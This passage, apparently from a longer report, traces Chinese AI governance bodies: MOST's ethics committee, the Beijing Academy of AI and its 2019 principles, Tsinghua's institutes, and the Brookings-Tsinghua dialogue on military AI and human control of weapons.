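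The rights listed before this sentence are mostly for customers who do not want to deal with a machine, so "human control" might mean only that a person can switch the system off. Xue has since used similar words in an ordinary sense. In a 2026 speech, which he revised for translation in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue 2026), he discussed how organisations should divide work between staff and AI, and wanted humans to keep ultimate authority and control. But "always" allows no exception for more capable systems, and anyone worried about superintelligence would want such a rule. The committee probably did not have to choose between the two meanings, because a member like Huang could agree to the sentence for one reason and a member like Li for the other.

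Neither document is law. CSET notes that the committee did not specify how the Norms would be enforced or mention punishments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that keeps a database of AI policies, classes them as non-binding.

### What the ministry and the academics gain

The committee gives MOST expertise and also helps it compete with other agencies. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) describes Chinese ministries as constantly jostling to get their initiatives in front of the central leadership. The committee's seven part-time advisers gave MOST a published position on AI governance in June 2019, more than two years before the CAC released a draft of its first regulation on algorithms. The committee also gave the ministry people who could speak to foreigners about AI ethics, which was part of the committee's assignment from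 the start.

Membership gives the academics a way to get their views into official texts. A professor who thinks the state should study the risks of future AI can publish an article, but officials may never read it. If a national committee's text makes the same point, other agencies can borrow the wording without appearing to take a risk. Membership also brings status. Zeng's research group lists the committee in BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* alongside his posts at the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

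As chair, Xue also seems able to criticize the state mildly. At the World AI Conference in 2020, he said that regulations on who owns data and who may use it were "still to be improved", according to the South China Morning Post. But he was asking for more regulation, which few officials would have opposed.

In return, the members' work is treated as the government's. Xue himself told CGTN at the launch that "the government" had written the Principles. A timeline of Chinese work on AI ethics by MERICS (2023), a Berlin research institute that specialises in China, lists the text under MOST's name and does not mention the committee. Both documents also contain the phrase "community of common destiny for humanity", a slogan of Xi's foreign policy. An outside reader cannot tell whether the ministry asked for the slogan and the clauses on future risks and human control, or whether the professors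 added them unprompted. Both texts are therefore poor evidence of what any one member believed.

### Voluntary ethics and the CAC's binding rules

Xue, the Principles' chief author, said in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020) that more AI companies had released internal management policies based on them. He was less satisfied with how companies treated personal data, and thought they should collect less of it and guard it more strictly.

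Xue was judging his own committee's work, and the article does not name any of the companies. The MERICS timeline lists one set of company principles, from Megvii, but Megvii's Yin Qi was on the committee, so this is weak evidence that the Principles persuaded anyone outside it.

In his 2022 article, Sheehan compared three Chinese approaches to governing AI and considered MOST's the lightest. The CAC wrote rules. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI", and certified its first face-recognition systems in November 2021. MOST relied on researchers and companies to supervise themselves. In July 2021 it called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal ethics committees. After the Norms came out, it encouraged leading technology companies to do so and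 to audit their own products.

Sheehan thought this approach resembled that of UNESCO and the OECD, which also publish principles and hope that others adopt them. He thought it looked out of step in China, where the state was intervening more and more directly in technology companies. He could see why foreigners might dismiss all three efforts as cover for China's use of AI in mass surveillance, but he thought they would then miss real changes in regulation.

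The CAC's rules overlap with the committee's ethics more than their purpose would suggest. The regulation on recommendation algorithms lets users switch recommendations off, delete the tags platforms attach to them, and get an explanation when an algorithm greatly affects their interests. These provisions are enforceable versions of the right to know and the right to choose in the committee's fourth principle. The regulation also bars companies from using algorithms for excessive price discrimination or to get users addicted. The rules on deep synthesis require platforms to label synthetic content that could mislead the public, and to prompt users to get consent before editing someone else's personal information.

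There is no good evidence that the CAC took these provisions from the committee. Sheehan traces the 2021 regulation to the party's alarm over news apps in 2017, and officials added the protections for workers and users later. The CAC also published its draft a month before the Ethical Norms came out. The two documents may share values simply because those values were widely discussed at the time.

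The CAC's draft rules on generative AI of April 2023 required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which may be impossible for a chatbot. The final version was considerably less strict. The CAC's three regulations contain plenty about fake news, "positive energy" and the "correct political direction", but Sheehan mentions nothing like the committee's sentence on the risks of more advanced AI in his accounts of them. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), he wrote that the CAC had begun to look beyond the political risks of content only in about the past two years.

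MOST's approach probably influenced the CAC's work once before then. In September 2021, nine agencies, including MOST, signed a three-year plan for governing internet algorithms. The CAC was clearly the main author, but the plan also calls for companies to set up ethics committees, and Sheehan suspects that MOST asked for this. The CAC therefore took mostly organisational measures from MOST, and the concern with future AI stayed in the committee's own documents.

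### The committee and its members since 2021

Little is public about the committee's work since the Norms. Sheehan's 2023 table of notable Chinese documents on AI governance includes the committee's two texts, and his 2026 guide does not mention a newer one. The committee still exists, at least in name. The newsletter that published Xue's speech in 2026 introduced him as the committee's chair.

MOST, the ministry behind the committee, changed in 2023, when the party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and made MOST the commission's office. The ministry moved closer to the party leadership, gave up some of its peripheral duties and concentrated on scientific strategy. According to Sheehan, it has since been less involved in domestic regulation, but some of the principles from its expert committees still influence the language of major documents, including the Global AI Governance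 Initiative, China's October 2023 statement on how the world should govern AI.

MOST's ethics committees have also become mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces the idea from the party's and State Council's 2022 opinions, through general rules on ethics review in 2023, to measures specifically for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued those measures with nine other agencies on 3 April 2026. (Sheehan dates the final regulation to 2025, perhaps with an earlier draft in mind.) MOST, whose advisers had introduced ethical norms for AI in China, did not lead this work. Institutions are still mainly responsible for reviewing themselves.

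Several members have since become better known than the committee. Xue also leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and in May 2026 he joined a discussion at the US Capitol on the risks of advanced AI, at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. In his speech that summer, he focused more on how society would absorb AI. He compared today's language models to the engines of early cars, which needed roads, driving licences and insurance before they could change daily life. He also rejected the assumption that technology determines everything, which he thought underlay predictions of artificial general intelligence within two or three years.

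Zhou Bowen was still at JD.com at the end of 2019, when the company put him in charge of a new technical committee (Chen, 2019, *JD Group VP Zhou Bowen Adds Leadership of New Tech Committee*). He later moved to the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, where he became one of the leading Chinese advocates of more safety research. Zeng joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Huang already headed BAAI, where Zeng also worked, when the governance committee wrote its first principles.

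## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened on 14 November 2018, with China's minister of science and technology and the mayor of Beijing present. Huang Tiejun became its first dean, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The newsletter ChinaTalk describes Zhang Hongjiang as a founding chairman. Zhang had helped build Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and then run the Chinese software company Kingsoft.

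Beijing's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian, the city's university district, set up the academy with support from MOST. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) also lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, CAS and several companies, including Baidu, ByteDance and Megvii, as backers. BAAI was part of the Zhiyuan Action Plan, the city's plan for carrying out the 2017 national AI plan. "Zhiyuan" is also the academy's usual name in Chinese.

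In 2025 BAAI described itself as a "private" non-profit institution. "Private" probably refers to its legal form, since officials founded it and public money supported it. The Chinese news site Huanqiu calls it a "new-type research and development institution", the third the city had created, after ones for brain science and quantum information. Huang explained in 2019 that such institutions give selected scientists extra support without infringing the rights of the universities and companies involved. This helps explain how he could run BAAI while teaching at Peking University, and how Zeng Yi could lead a centre there while a CAS professor.

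Much of the early money went to individual scientists. In April 2019, BAAI promised to support 100 of them a year until 2021, each with more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) annually, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). If it had filled all 300 places and paid everyone at once, the stipends would have cost at least 150 million yuan a year. By January 2020 it had accepted 65 people, only four of them from private companies. Huang said they could pursue any AI project they liked, except those on a "negative list" that BAAI did not publish.

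Jeffrey Ding doubted at first that the academy added much to research. In ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), he examined Huang's claim that BAAI had released the world's largest dataset for training software to detect objects in images. The paper that introduced the dataset came from Megvii and credited BAAI only with support, along with two older funding schemes. Ding's "cynical take" was that BAAI mostly let bureaucrats believe they were doing exciting things in AI. He exempted its work on ethics and safety from this criticism.

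The Beijing Municipal Government says BAAI "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers in its first three years. The encyclopedia article *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* lists a staff of only about 100 in 2023, so scientists with jobs elsewhere presumably wrote most of those papers.

### Wudao

Ding's doubts date from before Wudao (悟道), the family of large language models BAAI introduced in 2021. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, translate and answer questions. Elmgren counts BAAI among the first organisations in China to develop such models, and writes that Wudao attracted attention because it followed OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 so closely. The South China Morning Post reports that people have long called BAAI the cradle of Chinese research on language models.

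BAAI announced Wudao 2.0 in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison favors Wudao, because its designers divided the model into many "experts" and used only a few of them for any given piece of text, whereas GPT-3 used all its parameters every time. Still, few laboratories had trained a model on that scale, and BAAI did so about a year and a half before ChatGPT's release.

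Wudao gave the academy's scientists experience with large models, which made them more interesting to foreign colleagues than ethicists who had never trained one. But it also gave BAAI a stake in the technology whose risks it was discussing, and so a reason to prefer safeguards that would not slow its own work. In a 2025 interview, Huang defined the academy's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" (Peking University Brain-inspired Lab, *Huang Tiejun*, 2025). Safety research seems to fit that description well, as companies have little commercial reason to pay for it.

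### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI worked on the ethics of advanced AI before it built any large model. In May 2019 it led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, with Zeng as lead drafter. The drafters' website and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) give the date as 25 May, while several other accounts give 28 May. TechNode (2019) places the release within a week of the OECD's principles on AI and about a year after Google's. By then many companies and governments were publishing such principles, and China had reason to join them.

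Peking University, Tsinghua University and two CAS institutes, the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology, endorsed the text. An industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also endorsed it. These companies supported the text only through the alliance and did not each sign it.

Seven of the 15 principles are for people who research and develop AI, three are for people who use it, and five are for those who govern it. Most deal with familiar subjects such as privacy, fairness, informed consent and employment. One, on "Harmony and Cooperation", calls for cooperation across regions and sectors to avoid a "malicious AI race".

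The fourth principle is "Control Risks". Developers should keep making AI systems more mature, robust, reliable and controllable, to protect the data, the system itself and the environment in which it operates. The English version uses "security" for the data, "safety and security" for the system and "safety" for the environment. In Chinese, *anquan* would cover all three. The English is thus unusually clear about who or what needs protection, including people outside the system whom an accident might harm. However, the principle does not mention a machine that resists control, and an engineer could apply it to a delivery robot.

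The last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "augmented intelligence", AGI and superintelligence, and calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. This was unusually direct for a state-backed Chinese body in 2019, when superintelligence was still a subject for philosophers and a few scientists like Huang.

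Its closest Western counterpart is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, drew up the 23 principles around a conference at Asilomar in California. Principle 21, one of the last five, which cover longer-term issues, requires people to plan for and mitigate the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact".

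Both texts call for preparation for systems that do not yet exist, but the Asilomar clause demands much more. Expected impact means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so anyone who accepts the clause must accept that even a small probability of human extinction justifies a very large effort. The Beijing drafters asked only that people encourage research and consider designs. They did not specify how much of either was needed or name the harm, so a reader who thought superintelligence might put many people out of work could endorse their clause as easily as one who feared extinction.

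Two other Asilomar principles have no equivalent in the Beijing principles. Principle 22 would put systems that improve or copy themselves under strict safety and control measures. Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The city government founded the academy to make Beijing a leader in AI, which may explain why Principle 23 was left out, though there is no evidence that the drafters discussed it.

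The Beijing clause may have had more effect inside China than abroad. Three weeks later, the government's expert committee published its own principles. Their last sentence, on the risks of future AI, presents its ideas in the same order as BAAI's clause and uses some nearly identical wording. Zeng and Huang belonged to both bodies, so the sentence probably came from BAAI. The official text refers to "more advanced" AI where BAAI's clause referred to AGI and superintelligence, perhaps because the committee's other members or the ministry found those terms too speculative for a government document.

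DigiChina thought in 2020 that the Beijing principles could guide Chinese regulation. That did not happen in the next few years, when the CAC wrote the binding rules with other concerns in mind.

### Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researchers

Zeng, a professor at the CAS Institute of Automation, studies brain-inspired AI, which tries to reproduce in software how nerve cells and brain regions work together. Like Huang, he expects engineers to learn from the brain, but he has made ethics a much larger part of his career. At BAAI he led the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety, which released the Beijing principles and was also supposed to work out how developers could put them into practice. In January 2020, DigiChina described him as one of China's most internationally engaged AI experts. He later served on several United Nations bodies, and in 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk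 of extinction from AI.

Some of Zeng's closest foreign ties were with the University of Cambridge, where researchers had been studying existential risk for several years. He became co-director of a China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, which linked his group with Cambridge scholars. In May 2020 he published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu of Cambridge and the philosopher Zhe Liu of Peking University.

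The five authors asked what hindered cooperation between East Asia and the countries of Europe and North America. They argued that misunderstandings undermine trust more than people usually suppose, and thought the common explanation, that the two sides have different values, was exaggerated.

They accepted that some differences are real, but gave two reasons why cooperation was still possible. Countries can cooperate on some questions without having common rules for every use of AI. They can also agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the values behind it. For example, two governments might both want hospitals to test a diagnostic system before using it, even if one appeals to patients' rights and the other to social stability.

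Their recommendations were mainly for universities, and were inexpensive and required no treaty. They wanted scholars to translate important documents, publish in several languages, and draw up research agendas that need people from more than one culture. They also recommended that students and young researchers spend time in each other's institutions and that major conferences alternate between continents.

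The argument works fairly well for the two sets of principles above. A Chinese and an American scientist could agree to study the risks of superintelligence without settling whether one state should be allowed to build it. It works less well where governments distrust each other for military reasons, because a better translation will not persuade a defence ministry that its rival's models are harmless. The people making the argument also had an interest in its conclusion, since they were recommending more support for work like their own, but they had at least tried cooperating themselves. By 2023, when the British government was deciding whom to invite to talks on frontier AI, people in Cambridge had known Zeng for several years.

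### How much safety research BAAI has done

Elmgren finds that Huang's calls for investment in safety do not seem to have affected how BAAI allocates its resources, and that the academy has not been a major producer of research on AI safety and security. By contrast, he ranks the Shanghai AI Lab among the most active in China in this area.

Elmgren also co-wrote a more generous account. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names BAAI as one of three Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it will do something harmful. The three institutions' tests range from checking for output that could damage China's image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. The paper does not say which institution ran which tests,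 and it adds that the quality and nature of the work are sometimes unclear.

These judgements are compatible. Evaluations can show that a model is dangerous, but they do not make it safer, and an institution can run many of them without doing much to solve the problems that Huang and his co-authors described in 2021, such as models that nobody can interpret. BAAI's best-known contributions to the subject before 2023 were a set of principles and Huang's survey of ethical principles and the techniques for applying them. Ding's praise of its ethics and safety work in 2019 makes sense because almost no other Chinese institution was doing even that much.

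Zeng's later career also weakened any claim BAAI had to lead this field. By 2025 he was directing the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a separate body that appears to test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues mention no current BAAI post in their profile of him. The academy kept a place in the field mostly by bringing people together.

### BAAI's foreign ties and the US Entity List

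The academy held its first large conference in the autumn of 2019. About 1,500 people came, among them more than 100 leading experts from China and six other countries, including the United States and Britain. A vice minister of science and technology and a vice mayor of Beijing spoke. The conference became annual, and in June 2023 it included talks on AI safety by well-known Western scientists.

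At the conference in June 2024, Chinese and Western participants discussed AI safety on a panel with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In response to his remarks, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute like those Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might establish one. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association for this purpose, as a network of existing institutions including BAAI.

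A month later the United States government added BAAI to its Entity List, effective 25 March 2025. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation American goods, software or technology. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 28 March, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring and trying to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". It said the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes".

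The bureau made these accusations against both organisations together, so it is unclear whether the bureau thought BAAI had developed the models, the chips or both. BAAI is much better known for models. The notice lists the two organisations at addresses on the same floor of a building in Haidian, which may explain why officials treated them as a pair. The notice does not identify any model, customer or purchase.

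Officials do not have to prove such a case in court. They need specific facts, which they do not have to publish, that give them "reasonable cause to believe" an organisation is acting, or might act, against American security or foreign policy interests. A committee from several departments can add a name by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) linked the group of 12 organisations that included BAAI to users with close ties to China's "military-industrial complex". The release is somewhat vaguer than the notice and adds no evidence about BAAI.

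BAAI opposed its inclusion on the US Entity List, saying it was shocked by a "wrong decision without any factual basis" (MLex, *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*, 2025). It also pointed to its public research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). It said it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and that its models had more than 600 million downloads.

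Neither side's statement settles the matter. Neither open publication nor participation in safety dialogues rules out military use. An army can download a free model, and a laboratory can publish most of its work and still do some for the military. But without published evidence, outsiders cannot judge how far the accusation applies to the academy as a whole, or whether it involves the people who worked on ethics and safety.

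The listing could severely affect BAAI as a developer, because the laboratory trains large models on advanced chips. The bureau will normally refuse a licence, and the restriction covers some products made outside the United States. The listing does not prohibit Americans from speaking at BAAI's conference or signing a statement with its scientists. Universities and companies may still prefer to avoid a listed partner, and a researcher who wants to share unpublished technical work may need a licence.

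Some prominent foreigners still attend the BAAI conference. Two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, addressed the opening ceremony of the eighth conference in Beijing on 12 June 2026, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026). One was the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, who spoke about AI and security and predicted that machines would be doing everything by 2050 or earlier.

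## Tsinghua University's institutes and their foreign dialogues

By the end of 2020, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin each led an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, Zhang and two Western scientists later convened the Ditchley meeting. By then, the centre led by Fu, a former diplomat, had been talking privately with Americans about military AI for four years.

Tsinghua opened in 1911 to prepare students for American universities, and the United States paid for it by returning part of the indemnity China owed after the Boxer Uprising. Singer and colleagues write that the university has maintained extensive partnerships abroad since its founding, though the American ones must have lapsed for some decades after 1949. Today about 80 percent of the students in its Schwarzman Scholars master's programme, whose dean is Xue, come from outside China.

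The university is also close to the government. Officials rely on professors for policy ideas, and Singer and colleagues call Tsinghua a preeminent institution for science and engineering. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, so a university's priorities rarely stray far from the state's. Officials are therefore more likely to listen to Tsinghua professors than to most others, and those professors are probably also more careful about what they say.

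### Xue Lan's institute and the United Nations

Tsinghua approved its Institute for AI International Governance in April 2020, according to the institute's *The Institute for AI International Governance of Tsinghua University*. Xue heads the institute, and Yao chairs its academic committee. Its researchers study foreign AI rules and make recommendations on Chinese ones.

Xue was already an established adviser and had chaired MOST's expert committee for a year. From 2000 to 2018 he held senior posts at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, finally as dean. Caixin's *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024*, a speakers' page for a 2024 forum, also lists him as a counsellor of the State Council.

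I-AIIG's main foreign activity is an annual conference, the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The first took place on 18 and 19 December 2020, with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as international partner. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2020* reports 70 guests and more than 200 online participants. UNDP (2020) called it the first forum of its kind in China. I-AIIG's *Agenda* lists a director-general from MOST and a United Nations under-secretary-general as the first two keynote speakers. Serving officials therefore took part, but they were there to give speeches, not to negotiate.

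The partners for the second forum, in December 2021, included the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where Zeng Yi already had collaborators. I-AIIG's *About the Forum* also lists the CAS Institute of Automation, where Zeng works; an AI ethics institute in Munich; and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which mediates in armed conflicts. According to Concordia AI, UNESCO, UN Women and the International Labour Organization have also supported the forum over the years.

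These ties suited official policy, since China has traditionally preferred the United Nations as the venue for international talks on AI. At a later forum, UNDP reports, Xue applauded the idea of a cooperation mechanism "within the UN system". Bletchley, by contrast, was organised outside the United Nations by one government, which chose the guests. The forum therefore did little to prepare China for that format, though it made Xue and his colleagues familiar to foreign researchers and officials. The connection with the United Nations has lasted. In April 2026 I-AIIG began hosting a research hub on responsible AI, described in *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026).

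The themes of the first two forums were cooperation after COVID-19 and a "balanced and inclusive" system of governance. Neither theme suggests that the organisers focused much on loss of control over AI. In remarks translated in Geopolitechs' *Xue Lan*, Xue asked whether AGI might one day become uncontrollable and threaten human survival, and said that many experts had begun to pay close attention to this question when ChatGPT appeared.

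### Yao's and Zhang's American careers

Andrew Yao was born in China, spent thirty years at leading American universities, and won the Turing Award for his work there on the theory of computation. He returned to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua, and has led its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences since it opened in 2011. The institute does research in computer science and runs the "Yao Class", an extremely selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded several of China's leading AI companies. Sheehan thinks Yao may be the most respected computer scientist in the country. Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise.

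According to Sheehan, Yao began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020 and spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way "to create a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that the species would eliminate them if they did nothing.

Zhang Ya-Qin made his career in industry. He earned his doctorate at George Washington University, worked in American corporate laboratories, and joined Microsoft, where he ran the Beijing research laboratory and became a corporate vice president. He then became president of Baidu, the Chinese search company.

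At Tsinghua, Zhang became dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020) reported its founding on 4 December 2020, although the university had introduced Zhang as its dean that June. The institute was to help companies modernise with AI, achieve breakthroughs in core technologies and train specialists. Xinhua's description does not mention safety. AIR also brought in BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, whom it lists as a distinguished visiting professor at the time of Ditchley.

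These careers were also foreign ties, and perhaps more useful than a formal partnership. A man who had spent thirty years in American computer science departments could approach a Western scientist as a colleague, without an introduction from a ministry or foundation. But these careers do not explain why Yao and Zhang came to worry about catastrophe. Many other Chinese computer scientists have worked in the United States, and few of them had spoken publicly about the subject before 2023.

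### Fu Ying and the World Peace Forum

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) dates from 7 November 2018. Tsinghua CISS (2026) describes it as a think tank that follows global changes and offers suggestions to policymakers. Fu Ying is its founding chair. The biographical note to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* lists her earlier posts as vice foreign minister, ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines, and chair of the Chinese legislature's foreign affairs committee. She therefore knew both the Chinese foreign ministry and Britain, which hosted the 2023 summit.

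CISS organises the World Peace Forum, an annual security conference that Tsinghua has hosted since 2012. China's vice president, Wang Qishan, spoke at its opening in July 2019, according to the Berggruen Institute (2019). The institute, an American think tank, supported the event together with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity.

Fu chaired a session on AI there on 9 July. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes Sub-Forum On "Artificial Intelligence: Technology And Governance"* describes it in detail. Zhang Bo talked about the dangers of immature technology and of misuse, and he later said that people had already lost control of neural networks. Zeng wanted a "strategic design" for the next 30 to 40 years of AI.

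The foreign military analysts had more immediate worries. Lora Saalman, of a Stockholm peace research institute, said that machine learning could encourage arms races and instability. Paul Scharre, of a Washington defence think tank, wanted humans to keep control of military decisions. But Tom Stefanick of Brookings, another Washington think tank, thought AI was unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future. Two Tsinghua students presented a survey in which young Chinese people worried mainly about jobs, shopping and their personal data.

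In the same year Fu led the drafting of a set of AI principles. One of them, according to Singer and colleagues, was that AI should be safe/secure and controllable. The wording echoes Xi's 2018 formula, so it does not show whether Fu was thinking of weapons, hackers or superintelligence. Her other remarks from that time concern relations between states. In a November 2019 speech, which China-US Focus published in English, she said China and the United States first had to decide whether to face the technology's future together or "turn each other into enemies".

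### How the dialogue with Brookings worked

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025) is the transcript of a public discussion among participants in the talks. In it, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that the talks began when Brookings approached Fu after the July session and asked about a dialogue on AI and national security. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, traced the idea to his own earlier conversation with an unnamed senior leader. Both accounts may be right, since Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute paid for the talks.

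The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019, the second in Munich in February 2020, and the third online that October. By June 2026 there had been 14, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, said he had feared an arms race in which each country would see the other invest in military AI and invest more itself, perhaps leading to a war that neither wanted. He thought two countries could make progress faster than a large conference, because rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had also started between two powers before other countries adopted them.

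John Allen, a retired Marine general who was president of Brookings at the time, led the American side, with Fu as his counterpart. Colin Kahl, formerly President Biden's under secretary of defense for policy, later took over from Allen. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team, most of them scholars of international relations. Two are retired senior colonels who worked at the National Defense University, one is a specialist in military law, and one runs an institute at a state think tank on international relations. Liu Wei, who heads a laboratory on human-computer interaction, is one of the few with a technical post. The report adds that "a few important team members" did not want their names published.

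Nobody on the list held government office, but retired colonels and think-tank directors know what officials will accept and can report back to them. Their agreement was therefore better evidence of the government's position than a computer scientist's would have been, and they presumably had less room to improvise.

The participants kept everything confidential at first. Meserole said this reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations built trust, which helped when the pandemic forced the talks online. He remembered a few years passing before anyone published anything, but Fu and Allen described the first three rounds in December 2020, fourteen months after the talks began.

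Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how they understood the technology. Meserole thought the most valuable were about failure modes, the ways in which an AI system can go wrong. If American planners think their Chinese counterparts do not know how easily such systems fail, they will expect China to deploy them without proper safeguards, and will be tempted to cut corners themselves to keep up. Chinese planners may reason in the same way about the Americans. Seeing in writing that the other side understands the problem weakens this argument for haste but does not remove it, because an army can understand a danger and still accept it.

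Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, introduced scenarios, which were simple at first. In some, a weapon that used AI did something nobody intended, and participants had to work out how to stop the fighting from spreading. Others dealt with disinformation or nuclear weapons. Schneider wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, which let people discuss it without defending their own side. The two teams took turns proposing cases, and she learned something about what each country feared most from how their cases differed. When they met in person, Chinese and American participants sometimes played on the same team.

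Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, said the games showed him why AI might make a crisis worse. Commanders would get better information sooner, but they would also face new uncertainties that could lead them to escalate. He said almost everyone in the room insisted on keeping a human in the loop.

The teams also compared definitions after finding that they used the same words differently. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings 42, and they had agreed on how to interpret 25. The final product, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, was less ambitious. First published on 30 August 2024, it consists of two parallel glossaries, one by each team, so that readers can see where the meanings differ. Dong Ting of CISS said that discussing terms such as "meaningful human control" was useful because it showed why the two sides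 defined them differently. Xiao said an official precedent had encouraged the teams, a joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work.

### What Fu and Allen agreed

The essays of December 2020 best show what the participants discussed before ChatGPT. Fu and Allen each wrote an essay for *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), Fu from Beijing and Allen from Washington. Allen listed four subjects. The first was whether some targets or regions should be off limits to weapons that use AI. The second was how escalation could be prevented by human oversight and the rule of proportionality, which forbids harm to civilians that is excessive relative to the military gain. The third was whether to restrict the data used to train such weapons and forbid attacks that corrupt it, for instance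 by making software mistake civilian targets for military ones. The fourth was what China and the United States should do to promote international norms.

Fu doubted that countries would agree on a total ban on autonomous weapons, and considered the military use of AI "all but inevitable". She preferred to apply existing international law and identify things that AI weapons must never do. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale from semi-automated to fully automated, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, so that rules could set how much a human must do at each step.

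Both teams affirmed that such weapons should comply with international law, especially proportionality and the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that they should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The teams also agreed to keep talking. Allen stressed that these were the views of the experts and not necessarily of their governments.

The word "appropriate" leaves open whether an officer must approve each strike or only the general mission, so the two armies could both accept the sentence and build very different weapons.

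### What Hass and Kahl say the talks achieved

In April 2024 Brookings published *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, in which Kahl and Ryan Hass, the director of its China centre, looked back on the dialogue. They wrote that it had shown Chinese and American experts could narrow their differences and "puncture myths" about how each side uses AI. They repeated the 2020 points on law and oversight and added a more specific one, that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu and Allen had not listed this in 2020, so the teams either agreed on it later or kept it private at first.

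Hass and Kahl also said the teams had worked discreetly in part to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. On 15 November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI, and the governments held its first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima in November 2024, the presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In the 2025 discussion, Kahl said the participants were proud of this.

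The talks may have influenced the presidents' agreement, but the order of events doesn't prove that they did. Hass and Kahl were judging their own project, and they stopped short of claiming that it had caused the agreement. Both governments could have concluded without a think tank's help that a computer should not start a nuclear war. More plausibly, the talks helped because officials knew before they met that Chinese and American specialists could discuss the matter and accept the same sentence. Xiao claimed less for the talks than her American colleagues did. She thought the teams had come to understand and trust each other, but that political tension had limited their progress and every new round of sanctions made the talks harder.

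Schneider noted in 2025 that the United States had already published policies on the military use of AI, while the participants were still waiting for comparable statements from China.

### Weapons experts and scientists worried about loss of control

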